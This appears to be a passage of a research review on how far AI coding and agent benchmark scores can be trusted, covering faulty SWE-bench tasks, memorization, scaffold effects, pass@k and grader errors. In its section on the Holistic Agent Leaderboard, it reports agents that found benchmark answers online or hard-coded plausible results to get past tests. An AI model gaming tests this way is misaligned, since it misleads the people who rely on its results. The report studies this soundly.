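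A system might score above 83.6%, since some of the faulty tasks, which OpenAI described as "extremely difficult or impossible", may be solvable. A lower score may also include unearned passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If a system scoring 80.9% had passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, it would have solved only about 89% of the sound ones. So two systems with the same overall score could differ noticeably in how well they program.

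An earlier estimate, by Brand and Denain in June 2025, was lower than OpenAI's. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 suggests that about 6% of Verified is faulty. Applying it also to the tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved gives 10%. OpenAI checked more than three times as many tasks, with more reviewers for each, so its figure is probably better. It could still be too low, because the audit excluded the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and a model can pass an unfair test if it knows what the test requires.

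### Signs of contamination

Half of the Verified tasks are from 2020 or earlier, and the issues, the fixes and later versions of each project are public. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found little difference in performance between older and newer tasks, and in 2024, Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent's success did not depend on an issue's age. Such comparisons no longer work for current models, because their training data extends past the date of every task.

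OpenAI therefore looked for direct signs that models had memorized the tasks. One Django task has tests that require a new parameter, "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly mention. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and it was added in 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task. It gave GPT-5 the issue, the fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to elicit details from the other model without revealing too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced the key condition in Django's fix after receiving only a phrase from one issue. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and gave details of the issue, along with the corrected pattern for usernames and the exact line numbers of the change.

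The evidence about Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy word for word, but the programmers' fix had deleted those lines. Claude could have learned them from any copy of Astropy made before the fix, and remembering them would hardly help because every agent gets the old code anyway.

OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. It showed that all the models it tested had memorized material from some tasks, but did not publish the share of tasks affected or how many points memorization added to scores. A model that can recite a fix when prompted may also be able to work it out. The strongest evidence comes from cases like "edit_only", where the issue alone does not contain enough information to pass.

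Agents can also find the existing fix during the test, because a copy of a project normally includes its full history of changes, even those made after the issue was reported. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks network access. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI has stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too.

Some researchers call it a "solution leak" when an issue suggests its own solution. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often include a suggested fix and many projects ask for one.

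### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

A patch can pass SWE-bench's tests and still not be good enough to use. Wang and colleagues found that some passing patches fail the project's full set of tests. A reviewer would also consider how clear the code is and whether it follows the project's conventions.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 model-written patches. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and METR did not tell them which patches came from models.

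The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though their projects had merged all of them. METR took this as a measure of how inconsistent reviews are and divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about half of the passing patches. Averaged over the models, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score with the adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

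The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on a small sample of 47 fixes. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% is about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The models' adjusted acceptance rates would still be below their benchmark scores at either end of the range, since the unadjusted rates were only a third to a half of those scores.

Some patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. GPT-5 did notably worse on code quality than the Claude models. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests can't measure.

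The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human programmer can revise a patch after a review. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. However, the maintainers were lenient in ignoring the lack of new tests, which they would normally require. METR also found that acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, by about 10 points a year, but this depended on which models it included and did not hold for scikit-learn.

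One of METR's results seems to contradict the 59.4% in OpenAI's audit. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. Several factors may explain the difference. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, while METR's patches included some from weaker models, whose failures are more often due to wrong code. Maintainers may also reject a patch that works. And with only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

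### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks from both public and private repositories. OpenAI had prompted models to check for contamination and found fewer and milder signs of it in Pro than in Verified. No model could reproduce a complete Pro fix from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation within months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks, using an automated filter that flagged 286 as suspicious. Codex-based agents ran the tests and inspected the code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review of the same 286, with five software engineers per task, the engineers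 judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the 731. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

Most of the faults also occur in Verified, such as tests that accept only one implementation and instructions that omit something the tests require. Some instructions suggest the wrong behaviour. Other tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete solution passes. Thin tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the review by agents.

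Some broken tasks can evidently be passed. The best system's score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Thin tests can account for about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. The system passed the others despite strict tests or faulty instructions. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the fix before, or the reviewers may have marked sound tasks as broken. OpenAI's figures don't show which, so subtracting 30% from 100% doesn't necessarily give the highest possible score on Pro.

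The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also runs the benchmark. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS reports that it reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 with the same agent, Codex. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported those scores accurately, but it doesn't show that the benchmark's tests are correct, because a faulty test would give the same wrong result in both runs.

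OpenAI traced the problems of both benchmarks to their source material, issues and tests that programmers write for colleagues who can ask questions. It now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. SWE-bench's creators have also moved beyond GitHub issues, though their website still features Verified. CodeClash, from November 2025, gives models a goal to pursue instead of a defined task, and ProgramBench, from May 2026, has them build complete programs from scratch.

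## How much of the rise came from models and how much from scaffolds

SWE-bench's best score rose from 1.96% to 80.9% in a little over two years, but the models, the scaffolds and the set of tasks all changed in that time. A leaderboard can't separate these causes, because each row gives the score of a whole system, including the model, scaffold, number of attempts and budget. Steel.dev makes the same point about its GAIA ranking. Budgets also vary; on SWE-bench tasks, for example, Epoch AI gives a model 2 million tokens, plus 20 million that it can reread from a cache, and then makes it submit whatever it has.

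To separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, researchers have to change one at a time. They can run one model in several scaffolds, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, or several models in one scaffold.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of comparison in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA, a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench's airline tasks. The 21,730 task attempts cost about $40,000 in total. Before HAL, researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

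The team used scaffolds designed for each benchmark. On three benchmarks it also tried a "generalist" scaffold, which uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on each. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on the SWE-bench tasks, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

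The best scaffold also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a leaderboard that used only one of them would have favoured one company's models. A higher reasoning setting did not reliably make up for an unsuitable scaffold, since it left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

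Kapoor and colleagues also searched the agents' logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find behaviour described in a rubric, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, they found that:

- In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.
- In over 60% of failed tasks on two of the benchmarks, the final answer broke an explicit instruction.
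- Agents that corrected a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to.
- In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Others wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the tests.

Some agents also took actions that would have been costly in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. From the logs, the team found that a scaffold in τ-bench's official code used worked examples from the test itself, and they discarded that scaffold's results.

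The first two findings mean that a low score can reflect a broken tool or a misunderstood format instead of a weak model. The third is harder to interpret, because mistakes may be easier to recover from on easier tasks.

### One model, two GAIA scores

HAL's website has added results since the paper. For GAIA it lists two scaffolds, HAL's generalist agent and Hugging Face's research agent, Open Deep Research. The table shows every model and reasoning setting with a score on both, as well as Claude Opus 4 High and GPT-5. "High" means a Claude model had 4,096 tokens for reasoning. The costs are for all 165 validation questions.

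| Model | HAL generalist | Cost | Open Deep Research | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | $178 | 30.9% | $452 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 High | 70.9% | $180 | 30.9% | $535 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 High | 68.5% | $562 | 25.5% | $1,474 |
| Claude Opus 4 High | 64.8% | $666 | Not listed | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 64.2% | $122 | 35.8% | $114 |
| o4-mini Low | 58.2% | $73 | 47.9% | $81 |
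| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4% | $131 | 37.0% | $415 |
| o4-mini High | 54.5% | $59 | 55.8% | $185 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | $74 | 50.3% | $110 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | $5 | 28.5% | $13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | $8 | 19.4% | $19 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | $273 | 57.6% | $1,686 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.3% | $5 | 24.8% | $11 |
| GPT-5 Medium | Not listed | | 62.8% | $360 |

The figures come from HAL's pages *GAIA Benchmark*, *HF Open Deep Research*, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*, *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* and *HAL*. Some rows on the GAIA page don't name the scaffold. In those rows, the generalist score is the one missing from the *HF Open Deep Research* page.

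The choice of scaffold changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 44 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst models within either scaffold. It also changed the ranking. Sonnet 4.5 has the highest score in the generalist scaffold but is far behind GPT-4.1 in Open Deep Research.

With the same reasoning setting in both scaffolds, Opus 4 scored 27 points higher in Open Deep Research. Opus 4 High scored 64.8% for $666 in one scaffold and Opus 4 scored 57.6% for $1,686 in the other, but those two results are not a fair comparison of the scaffolds because the reasoning settings differ.

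Opus 4's 30.3% in the generalist scaffold is suspicious. A higher reasoning setting more than doubled that score, but it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by only 8 points and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 4. Each result comes from a single run, so a technical fault could explain the low score. A similar problem may explain why Open Deep Research did so badly with the newest Claude models.

### CORE-Bench and the order of the changes

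In December 2025, HAL's team described an even clearer case in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team had reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the scaffold made for that benchmark. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and it scored 78%. Correcting grading errors raised this to 95%. The older Opus 4.1, however, did slightly worse in Claude Code. Before the corrections, the scores were:

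| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Replacing both the old model and the old scaffold raises the score by 26.7 points, but this gain came from the combination, so there is no single way to divide the credit. Replacing either one alone lowers the score by 8.9 points, and then replacing the other raises it by 35.6. The 8.9-point drop is only four of the benchmark's 45 tasks and could be chance, but the 35.6-point rise is 16 tasks and is very unlikely to be chance.

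The better result was also cheaper. According to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, Opus 4.5 cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent.

HAL's team was unsure of the cause but suggested two possibilities. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have made a stronger model perform worse. Tuning the 4.5 models can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier Sonnet 4 also scored higher with Claude Code (47%) than with CORE-Agent (33%).

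The HAL team had assumed that one scaffold could serve many models fairly, but came to doubt this. By 2026, HAL had grown to 26,597 attempts, but the team had stopped adding new models and was focusing on agent reliability.

### mini-SWE-agent, one scaffold for every model

SWE-bench's creators made the opposite comparison, keeping the scaffold fixed and changing the model. Their scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, is a plain ReAct loop whose only tool is the Linux command line. SWE-agent's developers say it has no special commands for searching and editing and never shortens the history.

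SWE-bench uses the same setup for every model and doesn't tune it to raise scores, but the setup has changed over time. Version 1 read commands from the model's text, while version 2 uses function calls. SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions may not be comparable.

In the launch post, SWE-bench (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65% on Verified in mini-SWE-agent, while most of the more elaborate agents scored around 70%. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reported that the best score in the simple scaffold was 76.8%, from Claude Opus 4.5, and that the top ten models were within 7 points of one another.

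*SWE-bench Verified* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists 88 results, 84 of them with mini-SWE-agent. They range from 7.8% for Cohere's Command A to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 69.0%, and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%. Both used the same scaffold, so it can't account for the 27-point difference.

Better programming may not explain all of Opus 5's passes. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's audit found faulty, and a model that has memorized the original fixes has a clear advantage on those. Because the scaffold stayed the same, the rise came from the models, but the scores don't separate skill from memory.

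Vals AI also tested two models in other scaffolds:

| Model | Scaffold | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

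The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, scored highest with both models. It cost two to three times as much as Claude Code and Codex and took about four times as long, so the extra work may explain its lead over them. Extra work is less likely to explain its lead over Factory, a commercial coding agent that cost nearly as much and finished 6 points behind.

### Repeated attempts

A scaffold can also raise a score by making several attempts and submitting the best one. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

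$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $k = 5$, this is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. A model that fails most of the time appears to be good, though its ability hasn't changed. In practice the gain is much smaller, for two reasons.

Tasks differ in difficulty, so the formula doesn't apply to an average success rate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in half the benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 30%, but five attempts per task raise it only to 49%.

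Even different models tend to solve the same tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks (34.7%) on its Senior SWE-Bench. At least one of the three solved 58% of the tasks, compared with about 72% if their successes had been independent. All three solved 13 tasks, compared with about 4 under independence. Repeated attempts by a single model probably overlap even more.

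The other reason is that something has to choose the winner. HumanEval's pass@k uses the benchmark's own tests for this, but an agent at work has no answer key. Suppose a scaffold keeps trying until a checker accepts an attempt, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $f = 0.2$, the success rate cannot exceed 68% however many attempts are made, and five attempts give 64% instead of 83%. On a harder task, with $p = 0.05$, the limit is 21%. Agentless had this problem in 2024, when it submitted a correct patch for only about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had written one.

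Some published gains still depend on using the answer key to choose between attempts. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that adds lessons from its mistakes to its prompt while it works. On GAIA, it raised the score of a system using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 32.7% to 57.0%. The largest step, 10.9 points, came from running two versions with different priorities and counting a question as solved if either got it right. Without that step, the scaffold still raised the score by about 13 points, to 46.1%.

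### Comparing scores at equal cost

Five attempts cost about five times as much as one, so a fair comparison of scaffolds must account for cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued for this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) and found that simple baselines on HumanEval, such as calling the model again when its code failed the example tests, could match elaborate agents for much less money.

HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the systems that give the best accuracy for their budget. The most expensive model tested on each benchmark reached the frontier in only one of nine cases, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it in seven. On GAIA, Opus 4 High cost $543 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet High and answered one more question correctly. Similarly, in Vals AI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% at $0.10 per task, while Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task and solved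 three more of the 500 tasks.

Costs in dollars soon go out of date, though. OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% by the time of the HAL paper. For DeepSeek V3 in Open Deep Research, HAL lists the same 28.5% result at $13 on one page and $77 on another, apparently because the pages use different prices. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but a token from a large model takes more computing power than one from a small model.

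### Whether models absorbed the scaffolds

SWE-bench's creators believe that scaffolds compensated for weaknesses that later models no longer had. In their launch post for mini-SWE-agent, they wrote that the models of 2024 would rerun a failed command unchanged, treat a command with no output as if it had never run, and get the spacing wrong in their edits. Scaffolds grew complicated to work around these errors. AI companies then spent heavily on training models to act as agents, and much of the added complexity became unnecessary.

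The scores on SWE-bench support this account. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 11.0% on Lite with a plain command line and 18.0% with SWE-agent's special commands, so it solved over 60% more tasks with the better scaffold. In mid-2025, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on Verified with a plain command line, and elaborate agents solved only about 8% more tasks than it did. Some of the rise from 11% to 65% may come from the change of tasks, but moving from even the full set to Verified only about doubled GPT-4o's score, and doubling 11% would give only 22%.

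METR found the same pattern on a different set of tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the companies' own agents with METR's general scaffolds. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has other copies of the model rate them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamples of the data and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither showed a clear advantage. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

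That seems to contradict CORE-Bench, where Claude Code nearly doubled the same model's score. The difference may come from the scaffolds Claude Code replaced. METR's was a plain loop, while CORE-Agent had detailed instructions that may have hindered the model. HAL's coding results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% on the 50 SWE-bench tasks in the generalist scaffold and 68% in SWE-agent, but Vals AI tested it on all of Verified with mini-SWE-agent and it scored 70%. SWE-agent's lead over the generalist scaffold therefore doesn't show that the model needed SWE-agent's special commands.

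In coding, probably much of the gain in 2024 came from scaffolds and most of the later gain came from models. A scaffold that doesn't suit a strong model can still halve its score, but an elaborate scaffold now does only slightly better than a simple agent loop.

The evidence for web research is less clear. Models need tools for searching and reading to answer most GAIA questions, so no scaffold is as neutral as a command line is for programming. HAL's two scaffolds gave very different results, and *SCOPE* gained 13 points without changing the models. For the systems that score above 90%, there are no published results from the same models in a simple scaffold.

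Training may also tie a model to a particular scaffold instead of making scaffolds unnecessary. HAL's team points out that a company can train its model to work with its own agent, which outside developers usually can't do. The model then absorbs part of the scaffold's contribution, and a test in a neutral scaffold would miss it.

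## How far the automatic graders can be trusted

An automatic verdict can mislead in two ways, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls failures of task validity and outcome validity. Task validity fails when an agent can complete the task without the ability it is meant to test, or has that ability but cannot complete the task. Outcome validity fails when the grader passes an agent that did not complete the task, or fails one that did.

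A better grader can't fix an invalid task. If an agent copies a leaked GAIA answer, the scorer should mark it correct, but the pass doesn't show that the agent can do research. A task is also invalid if a capable agent has no way to succeed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OSWorld, a test of agents on desktop computers, in which the task concerns the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data.

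Some faults could be attributed to either the task or the grader. When SWE-bench's tests require a function name that the issue never mentions, one could call the issue incomplete or the tests too strict.

### Five kinds of grader

| Grader | Used in | Good work it may reject | Bad work it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to an annotated call | API-Bank | A different valid call, or a sensible question to the user | A correct call that is followed by a wrong reply |
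| LLM judge | ToolBench, AgentBench's puzzles, a tenth of WebArena | An answer the judge misreads | A plausible wrong answer |
| String match | GAIA, much of WebArena | The right answer in another format | A list with the right answer somewhere in it, if the match is loose |
| State check | WebArena, parts of AgentBench | A valid result that the grader's author didn't foresee | A run that also caused damage the grader doesn't look for |
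| Unit tests | SWE-bench | A working fix that differs from the programmers' own | A fix that fails in cases the tests don't cover |

Exact comparisons mostly err by rejecting good work, because nobody can list every correct answer in advance, while loose comparisons and tests that cover too few cases mostly err by accepting bad work. For example, one SWE-bench task concerns missing values in seaborn, a charting library. Its test uses only data in which both coordinates of a point are missing, so a patch that Zhu and colleagues examined passed even though it raises an error when only one coordinate is missing.

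An LLM judge can pass wrong answers and fail right ones. One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge passed it. High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is reliable either, since ToolEval usually agreed with them even though its rules let unfinished tasks pass.

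The choice of grader can change a result greatly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when unit tests judged its patches and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Maintainers also reject working patches for poor style, so the tests' mistakes explain only part of the gap.

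### How grader errors change a score

Suppose an agent truly completes a share $p$ of the tasks. If the grader rejects a share $n$ of these successes and accepts a share $f$ of the failures, the measured score is

$$m=p(1-n)+(1-p)f$$

With $n$ = 10% and $f$ = 5%, the results are:

| True success rate | Measured score | Share of recorded failures that were successes |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18% | 2% |
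| 60% | 56% | 14% |
| 95% | 86% | 67% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

At a true success rate of 60%, the errors partly cancel. The agent loses 6 points for good work that the grader rejected and gains 2 for bad work that it accepted. At 95%, the agent loses 9.5 points and gains only 0.25, because it has few failures for the grader to accept. A developer who studied its recorded failures to improve the agent would then find that two-thirds of them were the grader's mistakes.

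Very weak agents, by contrast, score too high. An agent that truly completes 5% of the tasks would score about 9%, and about half of its passes would be false.

If $n$ and $f$ are the same for every agent, the errors shrink the differences between agents but don't change their order. Here, a true difference of 1 point becomes a measured difference of 0.85 points. The order can change if the grader suits one agent's habits better than another's. Suppose one agent completes 97% of the tasks and the grader rejects 12% of its successes. Another completes 95%, and the grader rejects 9% of its successes. With $f$ still at 5%, the better agent scores 85.5% and the worse one 86.7%. The same difference in $n$ would not reverse the order of two agents with true rates of 60% and 40%.

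### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies had used or that had won academic awards. They drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from this survey, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. It has sections on task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Its items include whether the tester clears all leftover data between tasks and whether the developers report confidence intervals.

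They then applied it to ten open benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, WebArena, GAIA, τ-bench, OSWorld, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench and MLE-bench. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. For some of the faults, the team ran experiments to measure the effect:

- On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent could score 38% without doing any of the work. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.
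- On SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them.
- KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- WebArena overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.
- Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's section on the Chrome browser, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

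The first two figures are the most an agent could gain from the fault, so they don't show that published scores were inflated by that much. GPT-4o's 35% may include many tasks it completed properly. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are better evidence about published results, because they come from rechecking the work of actual systems.

The team also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, its own test of whether agents can exploit known security flaws in websites. The corrections removed an overestimate of 33 points.

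The checklist's reliability depends on who fills it in. SWE-bench Verified met all ten checks on task validity in 2025, but OpenAI's audit in 2026 found serious faults in many of its tasks. GAIA got credit for an environment that doesn't change, although its agents search the live web, and none for guarding against contamination, even though its developers have always withheld the test answers. The general questions are still useful, and some developers now answer them in their own papers. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does so for a benchmark of scientific machine-learning tasks and lists the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

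Zhu and colleagues also want developers to estimate the effect of faults they can't remove. Their example is BIRD, which tests whether a model can turn a question into a database query. A recheck of 500 tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. They assumed that every verdict, pass or fail, had an 11.65% chance of being wrong. The leading system's score of 74.9% then became a range of 66.8% to 71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th.

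However, that adjustment depends on what the 11.65% is a share of. If the grader had misjudged 11.65% of real successes and the same share of real failures, the formula above would give the leader a true success rate of about 82%. An error rate is therefore of little use for correcting a score unless the auditor says whether it applies to the grader's verdicts or to the true outcomes.

### Two audits from 2026

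Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that the graders of five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed each run's actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs the models disagreed on and 30 of those they agreed on.

Of the 150 results graded as failures, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 22%). The agent had succeeded in 16 of these, and the task was broken in the other seven.

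WebArena's graders wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, including one in which the agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. WorkArena's graders, which check records in business software, made no errors in 24 runs. With so few runs, the true error rates could be from about 10% to 42% for WebArena and up to 14% for WorkArena.

The 15.3% is a share of recorded failures, while $n$ is a share of true successes, so converting one to the other also requires the agent's score. For example, if an agent passes half of the tasks, 10.7% of its failures were really successes, and none of its passes are false, then the grader rejected about 10% of its successes. The audit included no passes, so it doesn't measure how often these graders accept bad work.

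Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an agent to audit far more tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, checked each task's instructions, environment and grader for faults. It rated a fault as major if a competent person could hardly tell from the instructions what would pass. Across 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, it found major faults in 25.7% and only minor ones in another 15.1%. It found major faults in 20.6% of tasks in agent and tool-use benchmarks and 14.1% of those in coding benchmarks.

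Human reviewers of 56 major findings fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%, so some of the flagged tasks are probably sound. But the automated auditor also misses faults. It found major faults in 21 tasks of a 500-task SWE-bench set, apparently SWE-bench Verified, and in 85 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's audits found faults in 82 tasks in the first set and at least 200 in the second. The standards differ, but the automated figures seem more likely to be too low than too high, at least for coding.

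### The cost of each remedy

Correcting a benchmark takes skilled labour, and one round may not be enough. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, even though developers had screened its tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) treats this as evidence against relying on a single human review. Other corrected benchmarks also contain faults. In the runs that Dong and colleagues examined from the corrected version of OSWorld, 10 of the 57 recorded failures were wrong.

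Correcting a benchmark also means that new scores can't be compared directly with older ones, as happened with WebArena Verified. A developer could raise its own score by choosing which faulty tasks to drop, a risk that Wang, Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. This would preserve the comparison with older scores and reveal selective removal, but the audits would still need funding.

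Withholding the answers makes them harder to memorise or look up, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether they are right. Reviewers found most of the faults described here by reading public tasks and graders, which they couldn't have done with a fully private test.

Fresh tasks reduce the chance that a model saw the solutions in training, but people have had little time to find their faults. The automated audit found major faults in 70 of 200 tasks (35%) from SWE-bench-Live, which collects recent GitHub issues, compared with 4% of the 500-task SWE-bench set. Developers therefore have to screen every new batch, and a change in scores between batches may only mean the tasks became easier or harder.

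Reading trajectories can reveal faults that can't be seen in the task itself. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that without reading them, one can't tell an agent's mistakes from the grader's. It also recommends suspecting the task or grader first when every attempt fails. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' auditor found more major faults when they gave it recorded runs. On average, only 53% of the major faults it found with runs had also appeared as major in the audit without them. Inspecting logs also led the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team to discard a faulty scaffold.

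Checking the graders' verdicts takes time or requires trusting another language model. Dong and colleagues' two models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in almost half the runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the agent-assisted and human reviews of SWE-bench Pro reached the same conclusion on 74% of the suspicious tasks.

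### Whether rankings survive correction

Removing faulty tasks has usually changed the middle of a ranking but not the top. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues recalculated scores on SWE-bench Verified without the tasks that their auditor had flagged after reading recorded runs. When they removed only tasks with major faults, scores rose by about 5 points and most systems moved by no more than two places. When they also removed tasks with minor faults, scores rose by 11 to 13 points and some systems moved by eight places. The top three stayed in the same order both times.

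The largest changes in rank came from small differences in score. One system rose eight places as its score went from 74.8% to 88.0%, while another fell eight places even though its score rose from 76.8% to 87.5%. They were ten tasks apart before the correction and half a percentage point apart after it, so a buyer could reasonably have treated them as equal both times.

Rankings on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work with only 89 tasks, were less stable. The leader stayed first under both rules, and the top three didn't change when the team removed only major faults. But under the broader rule, the second-place system fell to fifth and the seventh-place system rose to second.

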